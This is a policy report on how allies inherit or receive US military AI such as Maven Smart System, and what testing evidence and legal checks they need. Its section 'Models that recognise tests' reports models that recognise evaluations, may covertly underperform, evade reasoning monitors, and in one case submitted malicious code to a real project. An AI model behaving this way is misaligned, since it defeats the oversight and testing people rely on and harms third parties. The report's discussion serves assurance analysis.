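An officer posted to another country's headquarters can encounter its AI even if no institution at home has adopted it. Denmark now has a full-time liaison officer in the Colorado headquarters, after the Pentagon decided to add Greenland to Northern Command's area. Denmark isn't a member of NORAD, but its aircraft have taken part in a NORAD operation around Greenland. Guillot did not say which systems the Danish officer can use. Even without a Maven account, the officer could send Copenhagen an assessment that Maven helped produce.

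### Passing on the output

An ally can also receive AI-derived intelligence without using the system, through the Machine-Assisted Disclosure function in MSS. According to CSIS, the function sends releasable products to partner networks and gives staff a central portal for processing disclosure requests, as well as a library of disclosure policies that uses a large language model.

Suppose an American analyst uses Maven to find a missile launcher and wants to warn an ally. The analyst's report contains a satellite image, a location and a sentence based on an intercepted call. Staff must determine which parts the ally may see, and may remove the sentence based on the call. The language model can help them find the relevant rule. Once the report can be released, the portal can send it to the ally's network.

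AI could be a great help with foreign disclosure, which is notoriously slow. A warning about a missile launcher is of little use after the launcher has moved. But AI may then have affected the report twice, first by finding the launcher and then by helping staff decide what the ally can read about it. A mistake in the second step could expose a secret or leave out an important doubt about the finding. The ally would have trouble noticing the omission, because it would only see a shorter report.

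CSIS does not say whether these products carry a label naming the model that contributed to them and its level of confidence. Without a label, the recipient may not know that it is relying on AI. It can still compare a product with its own intelligence and decline to act, which is a safeguard for a country with good satellites and enough time to check.

### Buying the same thing

Some governments buy their own compatible system, as Britain's defence ministry did in its agreement with Palantir. They can negotiate their own terms and run their own tests, which puts them in a much better position than a government that uses an ally's network. But the need for compatibility limits which systems they can buy.

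Canada's debate about the F-35 fighter shows how an ally's earlier decision can strongly influence a government's own choice, although the aircraft isn't an AI command system. Canada selected the F-35 in a competition, and the head of its air force told the defence committee that the aircraft combines huge amounts of data and does many calculations for the pilot. In January 2026 the American ambassador suggested that dropping the purchase would hurt NORAD, which he said needed interchangeable fighters. Fergusson had told the committee that decades of industrial integration with the United States leave Canada without real options for some equipment.

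### South Korea and the Middle East

The US-South Korean Combined Forces Command is structured much like NORAD. Its commander is an American general who has a South Korean deputy and also heads US Forces Korea. US Forces Korea belongs to Indo-Pacific Command, one of the headquarters covered by the Pentagon's 2024 Maven contract. Maven could therefore reach South Korean officers the way it may have reached Canadians, through an American commander who also holds a US post.

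This argument rests on the command's structure, not on a documented case of inherited AI. That structure may also change, because the two governments plan for a South Korean general to lead the combined command once Seoul takes over wartime control of its forces. An American would still head US Forces Korea and could bring American software to the partnership, but the overall commander would no longer be that software's main customer.

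US Central Command used algorithms developed for NORAD's Pathfinder to identify drones in the Middle East, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. Guillot, then Central Command's deputy commander, disclosed this and said the algorithms examine radar data that the system would otherwise discard as clutter to avoid confusing the operator.

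Canada helped pay for Pathfinder, and its radars supplied data. U.S. Central Command then used the algorithms thousands of miles away, against different drones and in different weather. They may have worked very well there, but good results over the Arctic would not have been enough to show that. Coalition troops on bases protected by radars there presumably depended on the same warnings, though the documented user is Central Command itself.

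### AUKUS and joint development

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has no standing military headquarters, but its members have tried to develop some of their AI together. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced that the three countries were deploying common AI algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A maritime patrol aircraft. The algorithms process data from sonobuoys, floating devices that an aircraft drops into the sea to listen for submarines.

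All three countries fly the P-8A, and the algorithms work with data from each country's sonobuoys. A model trained only on American recordings might do worse with British equipment or in Australian waters. If each partner contributes data and people, each can look for such problems before its crews get the software. Canada could do this only in part with Pathfinder, because it started paying after the prototype was finished.

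Joint development doesn't make the partners equal in every respect. The P-8A is an American aircraft, and the ministers did not explain who owns the algorithms or who can change them. Sharing an algorithm also means that if it misses a particular type of submarine, all three countries may miss it, whereas three separate algorithms might not all do so.

NORAD could move partway in this direction. Canada's defence research agency has a mandate to develop technology jointly with the United States, according to the Government of Canada's *Research and development for NORAD modernization*. The 20-year plan includes about C$4.2 billion for science and technology. If Canadian scientists used some of that money to build and test the algorithms in tools like CBC2, they would learn much more about the algorithms than operators can by using the finished software.

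### The routes compared

The table shows the usual position under each route. Its entries about inspection are partly inferences from who develops and runs the software, because most of the detailed agreements are not public.

| Route | Who chooses | Who can inspect | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-nation command, as with Pathfinder and CBC2 in NORAD | Mainly the United States, with Canadian money and feedback | US agencies and their contractors; Canadian operators can judge how it performs in use | Either country can leave NORAD on 12 months' notice; refusing one tool would take negotiation |
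| Lead country's network | The lead country | The lead country; partners see what their accounts allow | A partner can stay off the network but loses the shared picture |
| Embedded officers | The headquarters that receives them | That headquarters; the officer can ask questions | The home country can limit the officer's duties or withdraw the officer |
| AI-derived intelligence, as with Machine-Assisted Disclosure | The sending country | The sending country; the recipient can compare the product with its own intelligence | The recipient can decline to act, but may not know that AI was involved |
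| National purchase for compatibility | The buyer, from a range that its ally's choice has narrowed | The buyer, as far as its contract allows | The buyer, most easily before it signs |
| Joint development, as with the AUKUS sonar algorithms | The partners together | Each partner, for the parts it helps to build or has a right to see | Each partner, at the cost of maintaining an alternative |

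## What can a partner know about the safety of a system it did not choose?

Under most of the routes in the table above, the procuring partner can inspect a system much more closely than its allies can. This would matter less if the procuring partner shared its findings. But an ally can have a working account, a training course and a security certificate and still lack most of the evidence it needs to judge whether the system is safe for its own forces.

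### What an assurance case needs

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service, provided that people use it within its defined scope. Each programme decides which risks are acceptable. Country A could therefore make a sound assurance case that country B would reject because B is less willing to risk hitting the wrong building.

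A partner would need at least six kinds of evidence to check the claim. The right-hand column of the table is partly inference, because governments rarely explain why they haven't shared a particular document.

| Evidence | What a partner could learn from it | What tends to keep it from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model has learned from terrain, equipment and languages like the partner's own | Classified imagery; suppliers' worries about copyright |
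| Test design | Whether the trials resembled the partner's missions | Classified scenarios; export rules on technical data |
| Failure rates | How often the system misses targets or raises false alarms | Fear that an enemy would exploit the weaknesses |
| Operating context | Where, and for which tasks, the results apply | Usually the easiest item to share, though it can hint at war plans |
| Version history | Whether the results describe the software now running | Vendor confidentiality; frequent updates |
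| Incident reports | What went wrong after the tests ended | Classified investigations; legal and political embarrassment |

Even the operating context can be hard to establish, because a system's uses can change. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that MSS was expanding from intelligence work into logistics, budgeting data, modelling and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A test report on last year's tasks wouldn't cover these new uses.

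Secrecy has a sensible purpose here, because an enemy that learns a detector misses vehicles under wet netting can hide its vehicles that way. But it also hides the weakness from an ally whose troops rely on the detector. The United States has also become more secretive about test results in general. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon's operational test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which published a letter of complaint from members of Congress. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official justified the restriction by saying that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A Canadian officer in Colorado may have such a card,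 but most officials in Ottawa presumably don't.

Export rules add another barrier. American arms export regulations cover technical data as well as weapons, so an engineer who shows a controlled document to a foreign officer may be exporting it even if they are in the same room. Licences and exemptions exist, and Canada, Britain and Australia have some of the broadest, but using them still takes a lawyer's time, which is hard to justify for a question about one odd result.

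Suppliers have their own reasons to withhold information. For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One source called data provenance, meaning where the data came from and what was done to it, the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers. Concerns about copyright and intellectual property kept suppliers from being fully open about it.

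Powell and Oswald want supplier and customer to fill in a system card together, with contract clauses that oblige the supplier to disclose what the customer needs. This is a good solution for a customer, but a receiving partner has no contract with the supplier. Powell and Oswald recognize that a government with no relationship to the supplier has to collect and assess all the evidence itself.

Kapusta and colleagues want programmes to tell stakeholders about modifications and incidents throughout a system's life. They include the people who must use a system among those who need confidence in it, and a Canadian operator in North Bay fits that description. However, their framework doesn't assign roles, so it doesn't oblige anyone to inform the operator.

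### Why security accreditation does not fill the gap

Security accreditation is the evidence a partner is most likely to have, and MSS NATO is accredited. But accreditation covers information security, not how often a system is wrong.

In August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its chatbot portal, after both had cleared a standard called Impact Level 5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that this level covers cloud environments for storing and processing sensitive unclassified data. Models of very different quality could clear it if they had the same secure hosting.

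Some attacks can also get past both security and safety reviewers. Kapusta and colleagues describe a penetration-testing team that looks for familiar software vulnerabilities but never tries slightly altered inputs that an AI model would misclassify. A safety board then checks the robot's mechanical parts and doesn't consider such inputs either, so the robot is still easy to fool even though both reviews may be competent.

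According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, American authorisations can take 12 to 18 months, and Congress has written reciprocity into law so that one service can accept another's authorisation instead of repeating the work. Reciprocity makes good sense for security, because a program has much the same vulnerabilities on any well-run network, but less sense for accuracy, which can change a great deal with the data and where the program is used.

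### A detector in a new theatre

The most recent public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that year, the software identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. Maven may well have improved a lot since. But even if a partner obtained a newer accuracy figure, it would combine missed targets with false alarms, and it wouldn't show how common real targets were in the test. An invented example shows why an ally needs to know both.

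Country A tests a detector on pictures of a desert front line. The detector flags 95% of real rocket launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of other objects (its specificity). The pictures contain 1,000 candidate objects, of which 200 (20%) are launchers and 800 are trucks, cranes and sheds. The detector flags 190 of the launchers and 40 of the other objects, so 190 of its 230 alerts, or about 83%, are correct.

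Country B then uses the same detector to watch a river port, where only 2% of the candidates are launchers. Of 1,000 objects, 20 are launchers and the detector flags 19. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Now only 19 of the 68 alerts, about 28%, are right, although nobody has changed the software. In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are real targets,

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

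To get back to 83% at the port, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4%. The example is also optimistic because it assumes the detector's error rates stay the same at the port, when they would probably change.

A new language model can cause the same trouble without anyone moving. For example, a model might screen 1,000 reports from the port for preparations for an attack, which 2% of them describe. The old model had the same 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the detector. Its replacement catches 98% of the real warnings but correctly ignores only 90% of the other reports. The vendor can truthfully say that the new model misses fewer attacks, but the share of correct alerts falls from 28% to about 17%, and the officer on the night shift must read about 118 alerts instead of 68.

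### Three hundred trials without a failure

Some errors are so serious that country B would want to see none in a test. Suppose country A has a language model summarise 300 sets of intelligence reports, counts any summary that leaves out a warning about civilians as a failure, and records no failures.

The failure rate could still be above zero after 300 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Country A can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same approximate limit by dividing three by the number of trials.

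Whether a 1% bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on the job. US Army leaders hope for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and at that pace a 1% bound would allow ten failures an hour. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials were independent and representative of real use. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and ran 30 slightly reworded versions of each, the 300 results might contain little more information than ten would. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. An ally told only that there were "no failures in 300 trials" can't tell whether those assumptions hold, so it also needs the test design.

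The result doesn't transfer to a new theatre if the reports there are in another language or come from radio intercepts instead of patrols. If country A swaps the language model, the count for the new model starts at zero. Country B may reasonably expect a good new model to do about as well as the old one, and the testers can reuse their questions if the vendor hasn't trained on them. But until somebody reruns the trials, nobody has a bound on the new model's failure rate. The Pentagon made such a swap when it dropped Claude in 2026, and MSS NATO supports a different set of models anyway.

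### What experiments have found

Published experiments on language models in military planning mostly use war games. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then ran the same game with language models replacing the teams. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal at a high level but differed on particular actions. The size and type of difference depended partly on the model and on whether the researchers asked it to decide for a team directly or to simulate a discussion between the players first.

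Those models are now several generations old, and playing a strategic war game differs greatly from summarising drone reports. The finding that results depend on the model and its instructions seems more likely to last than any particular result, so an ally has good reason to ask which model and instructions produced a score.

Results from tests of factual reliability also vary widely with the task. On a benchmark called HalluLens, language models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions and, at worst, invented details about non-existent things 94% of the time, according to War on the Rocks. The rates are probably lower in MSS, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and a model that summarises documents it is given should invent less than one that answers from memory. An ally would need results from the actual task to confirm this.

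People who check the outputs can catch some of the errors. At the river port, a reviewer who rejected half of the false alerts and kept all the true ones would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 28% to about 44%, while one who accepted every alert would leave it at 28%. The benefit of review therefore depends heavily on how readily people defer to the machine. Psychologists call too much deference automation bias.

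*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on how the researchers described the AI aid.

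The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft, so trained officers may behave quite differently. The pattern is still worrying for a joint command, because a short course could easily leave a receiving partner's staff knowing a little about a system without having seen its failure rates. They may also have heard it called "combat-proven", as an American officer at SHAPE has described Maven.

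Officers who don't know where an AI system tends to fail are more likely to trust it too much or too little. War on the Rocks argues that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite operators to defer to them, but also that operators will bypass a system they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says troops need to understand the limits of AI and recognise when they shouldn't delegate a decision to it, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). An ally can train its own officers to do this, but it would train them much better with real examples of the system's mistakes.

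### Models that recognise tests

A shared test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently outside tests. In a September amendment to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and told readers to consider signs that the model recognised it was being tested. According to the news site Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, because of its higher rates of test recognition. OpenAI also admitted that it probably could not detect a covert attempt by the model to underperform.

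The system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute found a related problem when it investigated a July incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during one of the institute's own tests, submitted malicious code to a real software project (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. The improvement could be due to better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both. Recognition alone can't explain it, because telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower its attack rate.

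This undermines the weakest assumption in the calculation with 300 trials, which is that the trials are representative of real use. If a model can tell a test from an operation, 3,000 trials may be no more representative than 300. The procuring partner has the same problem, but it can at least compare the test results with how the model behaves in service, which a receiving partner with only a test report can't do.

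The concern applies mainly to language models that act as agents or have some reason to behave well under observation. An image detector has no comparable way to adjust its behaviour to a test, and a summariser's ordinary errors probably don't depend on whether it is being tested. Palantir's technology chief did not say which OpenAI models the Pentagon uses with Maven, so the findings on Astra may not apply to the models behind what an ally's officers see.

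### The Pentagon's rules on testing

The amount of evidence available to share depends first on what the procuring partner requires of itself. The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, revised by the Pentagon in January 2023, which requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous weapons before deployment. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen points out that the directive is internal policy, not statute, and that AI which supports decisions or generates targets falls below its threshold. An ally therefore can't assume that MSS went through the directive's reviews. The directive may also change. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the Pentagon was due to update it soon.

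In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). Hegseth told senior officials and commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

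Hegseth's strategy still calls for testing, through continuous field experiments with feedback within days. War on the Rocks criticizes what followed but considers the removal of many old barriers long overdue. Slow testing also has a drawback if troops have to keep using a worse tool in the meantime. The strategy orders officials to track deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but it doesn't mention error rates. Field experiments by American units would also mostly produce evidence about American use.

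The 30-day target would be hard to meet even for the modest test in the invented example. A computer could easily run 300 trials in that time, but experts would still have to write realistic scenarios and mark the answers. A partner would then have to obtain the results and work out whether they apply to its own missions. New models now arrive every few months, so the partner could still be reviewing the results for one model when the next replaces it.

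Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. An ally can learn from a vendor's limits on use, because they sometimes reflect doubts about where a product works safely. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and reportedly negotiated safeguards of its own, but Rosen notes that the contract isn't public. An ally that used to check a company's published policy for uses the model wasn't meant for may now have to ask Washington.

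The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. Assurance is one of its four pillars, and it requires agencies to guarantee that no vendor or adversary can modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. This should protect the American government from surprise updates, but it wouldn't protect Canada from an update that Washington approved without telling it. War on the Rocks points out that the memorandum did not identify an office to take charge of assurance or direct any money to it.

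The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 current AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks with using their projects in an operational environment, four said their requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten selected projects can't establish a rate for the whole department. But if a project's own officials don't know whether anyone will continuously monitor it, an ally has little chance of receiving monitoring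 results.

Military Times reports that the responsible AI team had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the coordinating council a charter. The AI office that houses the team and supports Maven was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, with no change to its existing programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

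### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in the field or in trials. Its staff don't develop weapons, which gives them less reason to overlook a bad result. An ally could take some comfort from that independence even if it never saw the full reports.

Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office in May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said that redundant and non-essential functions slowed deployment of the best systems. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left 30. The number had risen to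 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as having completed testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying new equipment. Staff warned GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid operational testing.

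GAO found that the Pentagon's remaining testing staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, though the reorganisation did streamline some processes. For about two months, they also struggled to access test data because an outside institute managed the database and the reorganisation had ended its contract support. An ally requesting test data during that time would probably have struggled too.

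GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops, but it did not confirm a case in which this had happened. Its review covered weapon programmes in general, so it isn't evidence that anyone tested Maven less. For an ally, the main effect is that an American decision to field a system is now somewhat weaker evidence that independent testers have examined it.

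### Would a small ally do any better?

The United States may still test far more than a small ally could. A contractor evaluated MSS continuously during its development, and American forces have used it on a scale no ally can match. Denmark couldn't afford 3,000 realistic trials of every new language model. If the choice is between American evidence that Danish officers can't see and no evidence at all, relying on the Americans could be sensible.

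But the United States has less capacity to evaluate AI than its budget suggests. War on the Rocks argues that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required, and that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks. beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* reports that, in GAO's work on AI purchasing across the federal government, some officials had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. A large buyer can run more tests than a small one without having run the right ones.

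American testers also have little reason to reproduce the conditions at country B's river port. Country B can do part of that work itself, even without the joint testing that some experts propose. If its staff check 100 of the detector's alerts by hand and find that 28 are right, the true share is probably between 20% and 38%. That range is enough to rule out the 83% measured in the desert, and the check doesn't require training data, source code or an export licence.

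Checking alerts won't reveal the launchers that the detector missed. At the port, the detector leaves 932 of every 1,000 objects unflagged, and only one of those 932 is a launcher. Country B would have to search tens of thousands of unflagged objects to estimate the miss rate with any precision. A large buyer with years of labelled pictures can measure it much more easily, so a small ally has more reason to ask for the miss rate than for any other figure.

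## What must partners check under their own rules before using another country's AI?

An ally may need a figure like the miss rate to comply with its own rules, as well as to protect its troops. These rules come from national policies on military AI, the law of war, and principles that NATO members have agreed on. Britain's policy is the fullest public example of a national policy and includes a passage on AI that other countries developed.

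### Britain's rule on foreign AI

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive applies to all the ministry's staff, including those who only use a system. It covers software that detects objects in surveillance pictures and decision-support tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics, so it applies to much of what MSS does. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

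Each main branch of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Under paragraph 113 of the directive, this officer must be satisfied that any AI or related data Britain is to use from abroad meets UK policy, though local staff can do the checking. *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible*, a 2022 paper, sets out that policy's five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Paragraph 113 also requires a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance. The directive does not list what this statement must contain for a foreign system, but the annual statements that each branch sends to the ministry's second most senior civil servant must be based on auditable evidence.

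The test is less strict when a partner uses British AI. Under paragraph 112, the officer "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" that the partner's use would be in line with UK policy. This is sensible, since Britain can't supervise how another army uses software. But if every ally adopted the same two rules, the stricter duty would always fall on the country importing the AI, which usually has the least evidence about it.

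It is less clear whether paragraph 113 applies when British forces receive only a system's outputs. Paragraph 111, which describes what allies may share, counts outputs as AI. If "AI" has the same meaning in paragraph 113, a British headquarters that receives coordinates from MSS must satisfy itself about the software that produced them. That would be very demanding, and the ministry may not have intended it.

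Under paragraph 40, documents and images that AI helped to produce must be clearly labelled as such, and for high-risk products the person who owns the risk should be able to see how the AI was developed and tested. British staff can't label a target list properly if an ally hasn't told them that AI contributed to it.

It is unclear whether the directive covers AI used in a joint headquarters. Paragraph 13 applies the directive where the ministry's own requirements lead to the use of AI, but Allied Command Operations wrote the requirements for MSS NATO. However, a British officer at SHAPE is still a member of the ministry's staff, and paragraph 114 commits Britain to applying its legal and ethical framework to AI it uses abroad. The most natural reading is that the directive covers British use of MSS NATO but gives Britain no extra right to inspect it.

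### Who has to approve the risk

Every use of AI within the directive's scope needs an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves it.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The branch concerned, which can delegate the decision |

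The rating combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. It measures residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This may be hard to judge for an ally's system. The usual safeguard against a detector's false alarms is a person who checks them. An assessor who overestimates how many false alarms that person catches could set the rating too low for the decision to reach a minister.

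The directive gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which broadly means the use of physical force. It does not specify whether this includes software that only recommends a strike. If the term excludes such software, a tool for finding targets could get less scrutiny than the weapons used to strike them.

### Can an officer comply without the supplier's evidence?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the directive's first year. Seventeen organisations had nominated responsible officers, including the Army, the Royal Air Force and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker. The list has no separate entry for British staff in NATO headquarters, who presumably come under the officer for their own service. The ministry called its implementation "formative" and said the most significant challenge was a shortage of qualified people. The document does not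 discuss AI developed by allies.

These officers also don't test or certify systems, and the ministry describes their role as "strategic and facilitative". An officer who is satisfied with a foreign system is therefore relying on evidence that other people gathered.

JSP 936 requires much of that evidence. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must have appropriate access to information about it, including its known errors and the setting it was designed for. The ministry must also document where training and test data came from, and repeat tests after an update. In an October 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), Luke Pollard, a defence minister, confirmed that AI acquired from outside the ministry must meet the same standards as AI developed within it.

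In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre gave British officials more help by publishing a handbook with templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and for system cards, which cover the risks of the whole system. The handbook's section on law and ethics was still unfinished, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*. A supplier with a British contract has good reason to fill in these cards. But Palantir's contract for MSS NATO is with NCIA, so a British officer would have to ask the agency for them.

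A direct contract might not be enough either. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property and technical data were written for patents, designs and documentation, not training data or model weights, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and identified eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including the adequacy of evidence. They concluded that the directive is a useful foundation but needs better methods and guidance, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

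Even an American programme office that is willing to help may not have some of the evidence Britain wants in the form Britain needs. JSP 936 requires a statement of where people exercise control and who is accountable in each agreed context of use. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the Pentagon's route for buying software against a fictional programme for targeting AI and rated the route's coverage of human oversight as only partial. The Pentagon has extensive guidance on responsible AI, but the software route does not turn it into mandatory planning documents or review gates.

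The directive leaves an officer some discretion, and its cover note describes much of it as an "aiming point". If security or intellectual property prevents full visibility of a system, the ministry should find another way to understand it well enough. It may have to build extra testing capacity of its own to compensate for missing evidence. The Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, might help, although testing one model would not cover the data feeds and map interface around it. Officials can also tailor requirements they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the additional risk.

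An officer could therefore probably satisfy paragraph 113 for a limited use without the supplier's evidence. For example, British analysts could search every picture as before and use the software only to suggest places to look again. Its misses would then leave the search no worse than before, and staff could measure its false alarms by checking a sample. JSP 936 allows this kind of comparison, in which the AI must be no riskier than the method it replaces.

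An officer would probably find it much harder to be honestly satisfied with a system that chooses where British analysts look or proposes targets for British aircraft, because a spot check of its alerts would not reveal what it missed. The directive forbids adoption where gaps in assurance leave too much risk. Tailoring the directive's requirements may still allow an officer to sign, so a signed statement would not show that anyone in London had read the American tests.

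### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Most NATO members, including Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, have joined the protocol, as has Australia. The United States and Turkey have not, though the Pentagon requires legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy.

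The protocol doesn't define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so it isn't clear that decision-support software counts as one. Like a map, the software doesn't injure anyone itself, and a person still decides whether to attack. Requiring a weapons review for every database that informed a strike would also leave lawyers little time to review actual weapons.

However, an army that uses MSS to choose targets has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if its bombs are decades old. It would make sense to review the functions that identify targets or match them with weapons, but not a tool that summarises fuel deliveries. Governments have not agreed on where to draw this line, so two allies could follow the protocol in good faith and reach different conclusions about the same software.

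The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI "in a weapon system", to find out whether and when they need an Article 36 review. That wording plainly covers the guidance software in a missile, but it may not cover a separate program that recommends using the missile.

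A country that does owe a review can't simply adopt an ally's conclusion, because Article 36 requires each party to apply the rules that bind it. Britain, Canada and Germany have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. An American lawyer could correctly approve a recommendation algorithm that sometimes ranks a cluster munition first. The same algorithm would have to filter out cluster munitions before a British artillery officer could follow its advice. The ally's test results and legal reasoning are still useful evidence, especially for a small legal office.

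The protocol does not require countries to publish their reviews, and they rarely do. A receiving partner may therefore not know whether its ally reviewed MSS. It might also conclude that it does not have to conduct its own review. Germany, for example, could argue that it has neither acquired nor adopted MSS, since NATO's agency bought the system and the German forces declined it. NATO itself is not a party to the protocol, and each government could assume that someone else is responsible for the review.

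"Adoption" is a broad word that could well cover a government letting its officers use a system every day to plan attacks. This seems the better reading, because otherwise allies could avoid reviews by buying through a common agency. A government that reads the word more narrowly still has to follow the law in each attack, which raises the question of who is responsible for unlawful harm.

A headquarters that changes models every few months also needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new review. A new detector probably does, but a cosmetic change such as a new map font clearly doesn't.

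### NATO's principles and review board

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO and its members committed to following the principles for AI that they "develop and consider for deployment", which includes a system that one ally chose and another is considering using. But the commitment is political and sets no acceptable error rate.

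The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps put the principles into practice. Each NATO country nominates one member, who can come from government, academia, business or civil society. The board develops toolkits and standards and gives members a place to share experience. It must also avoid unnecessary barriers to the rapid adoption of AI.

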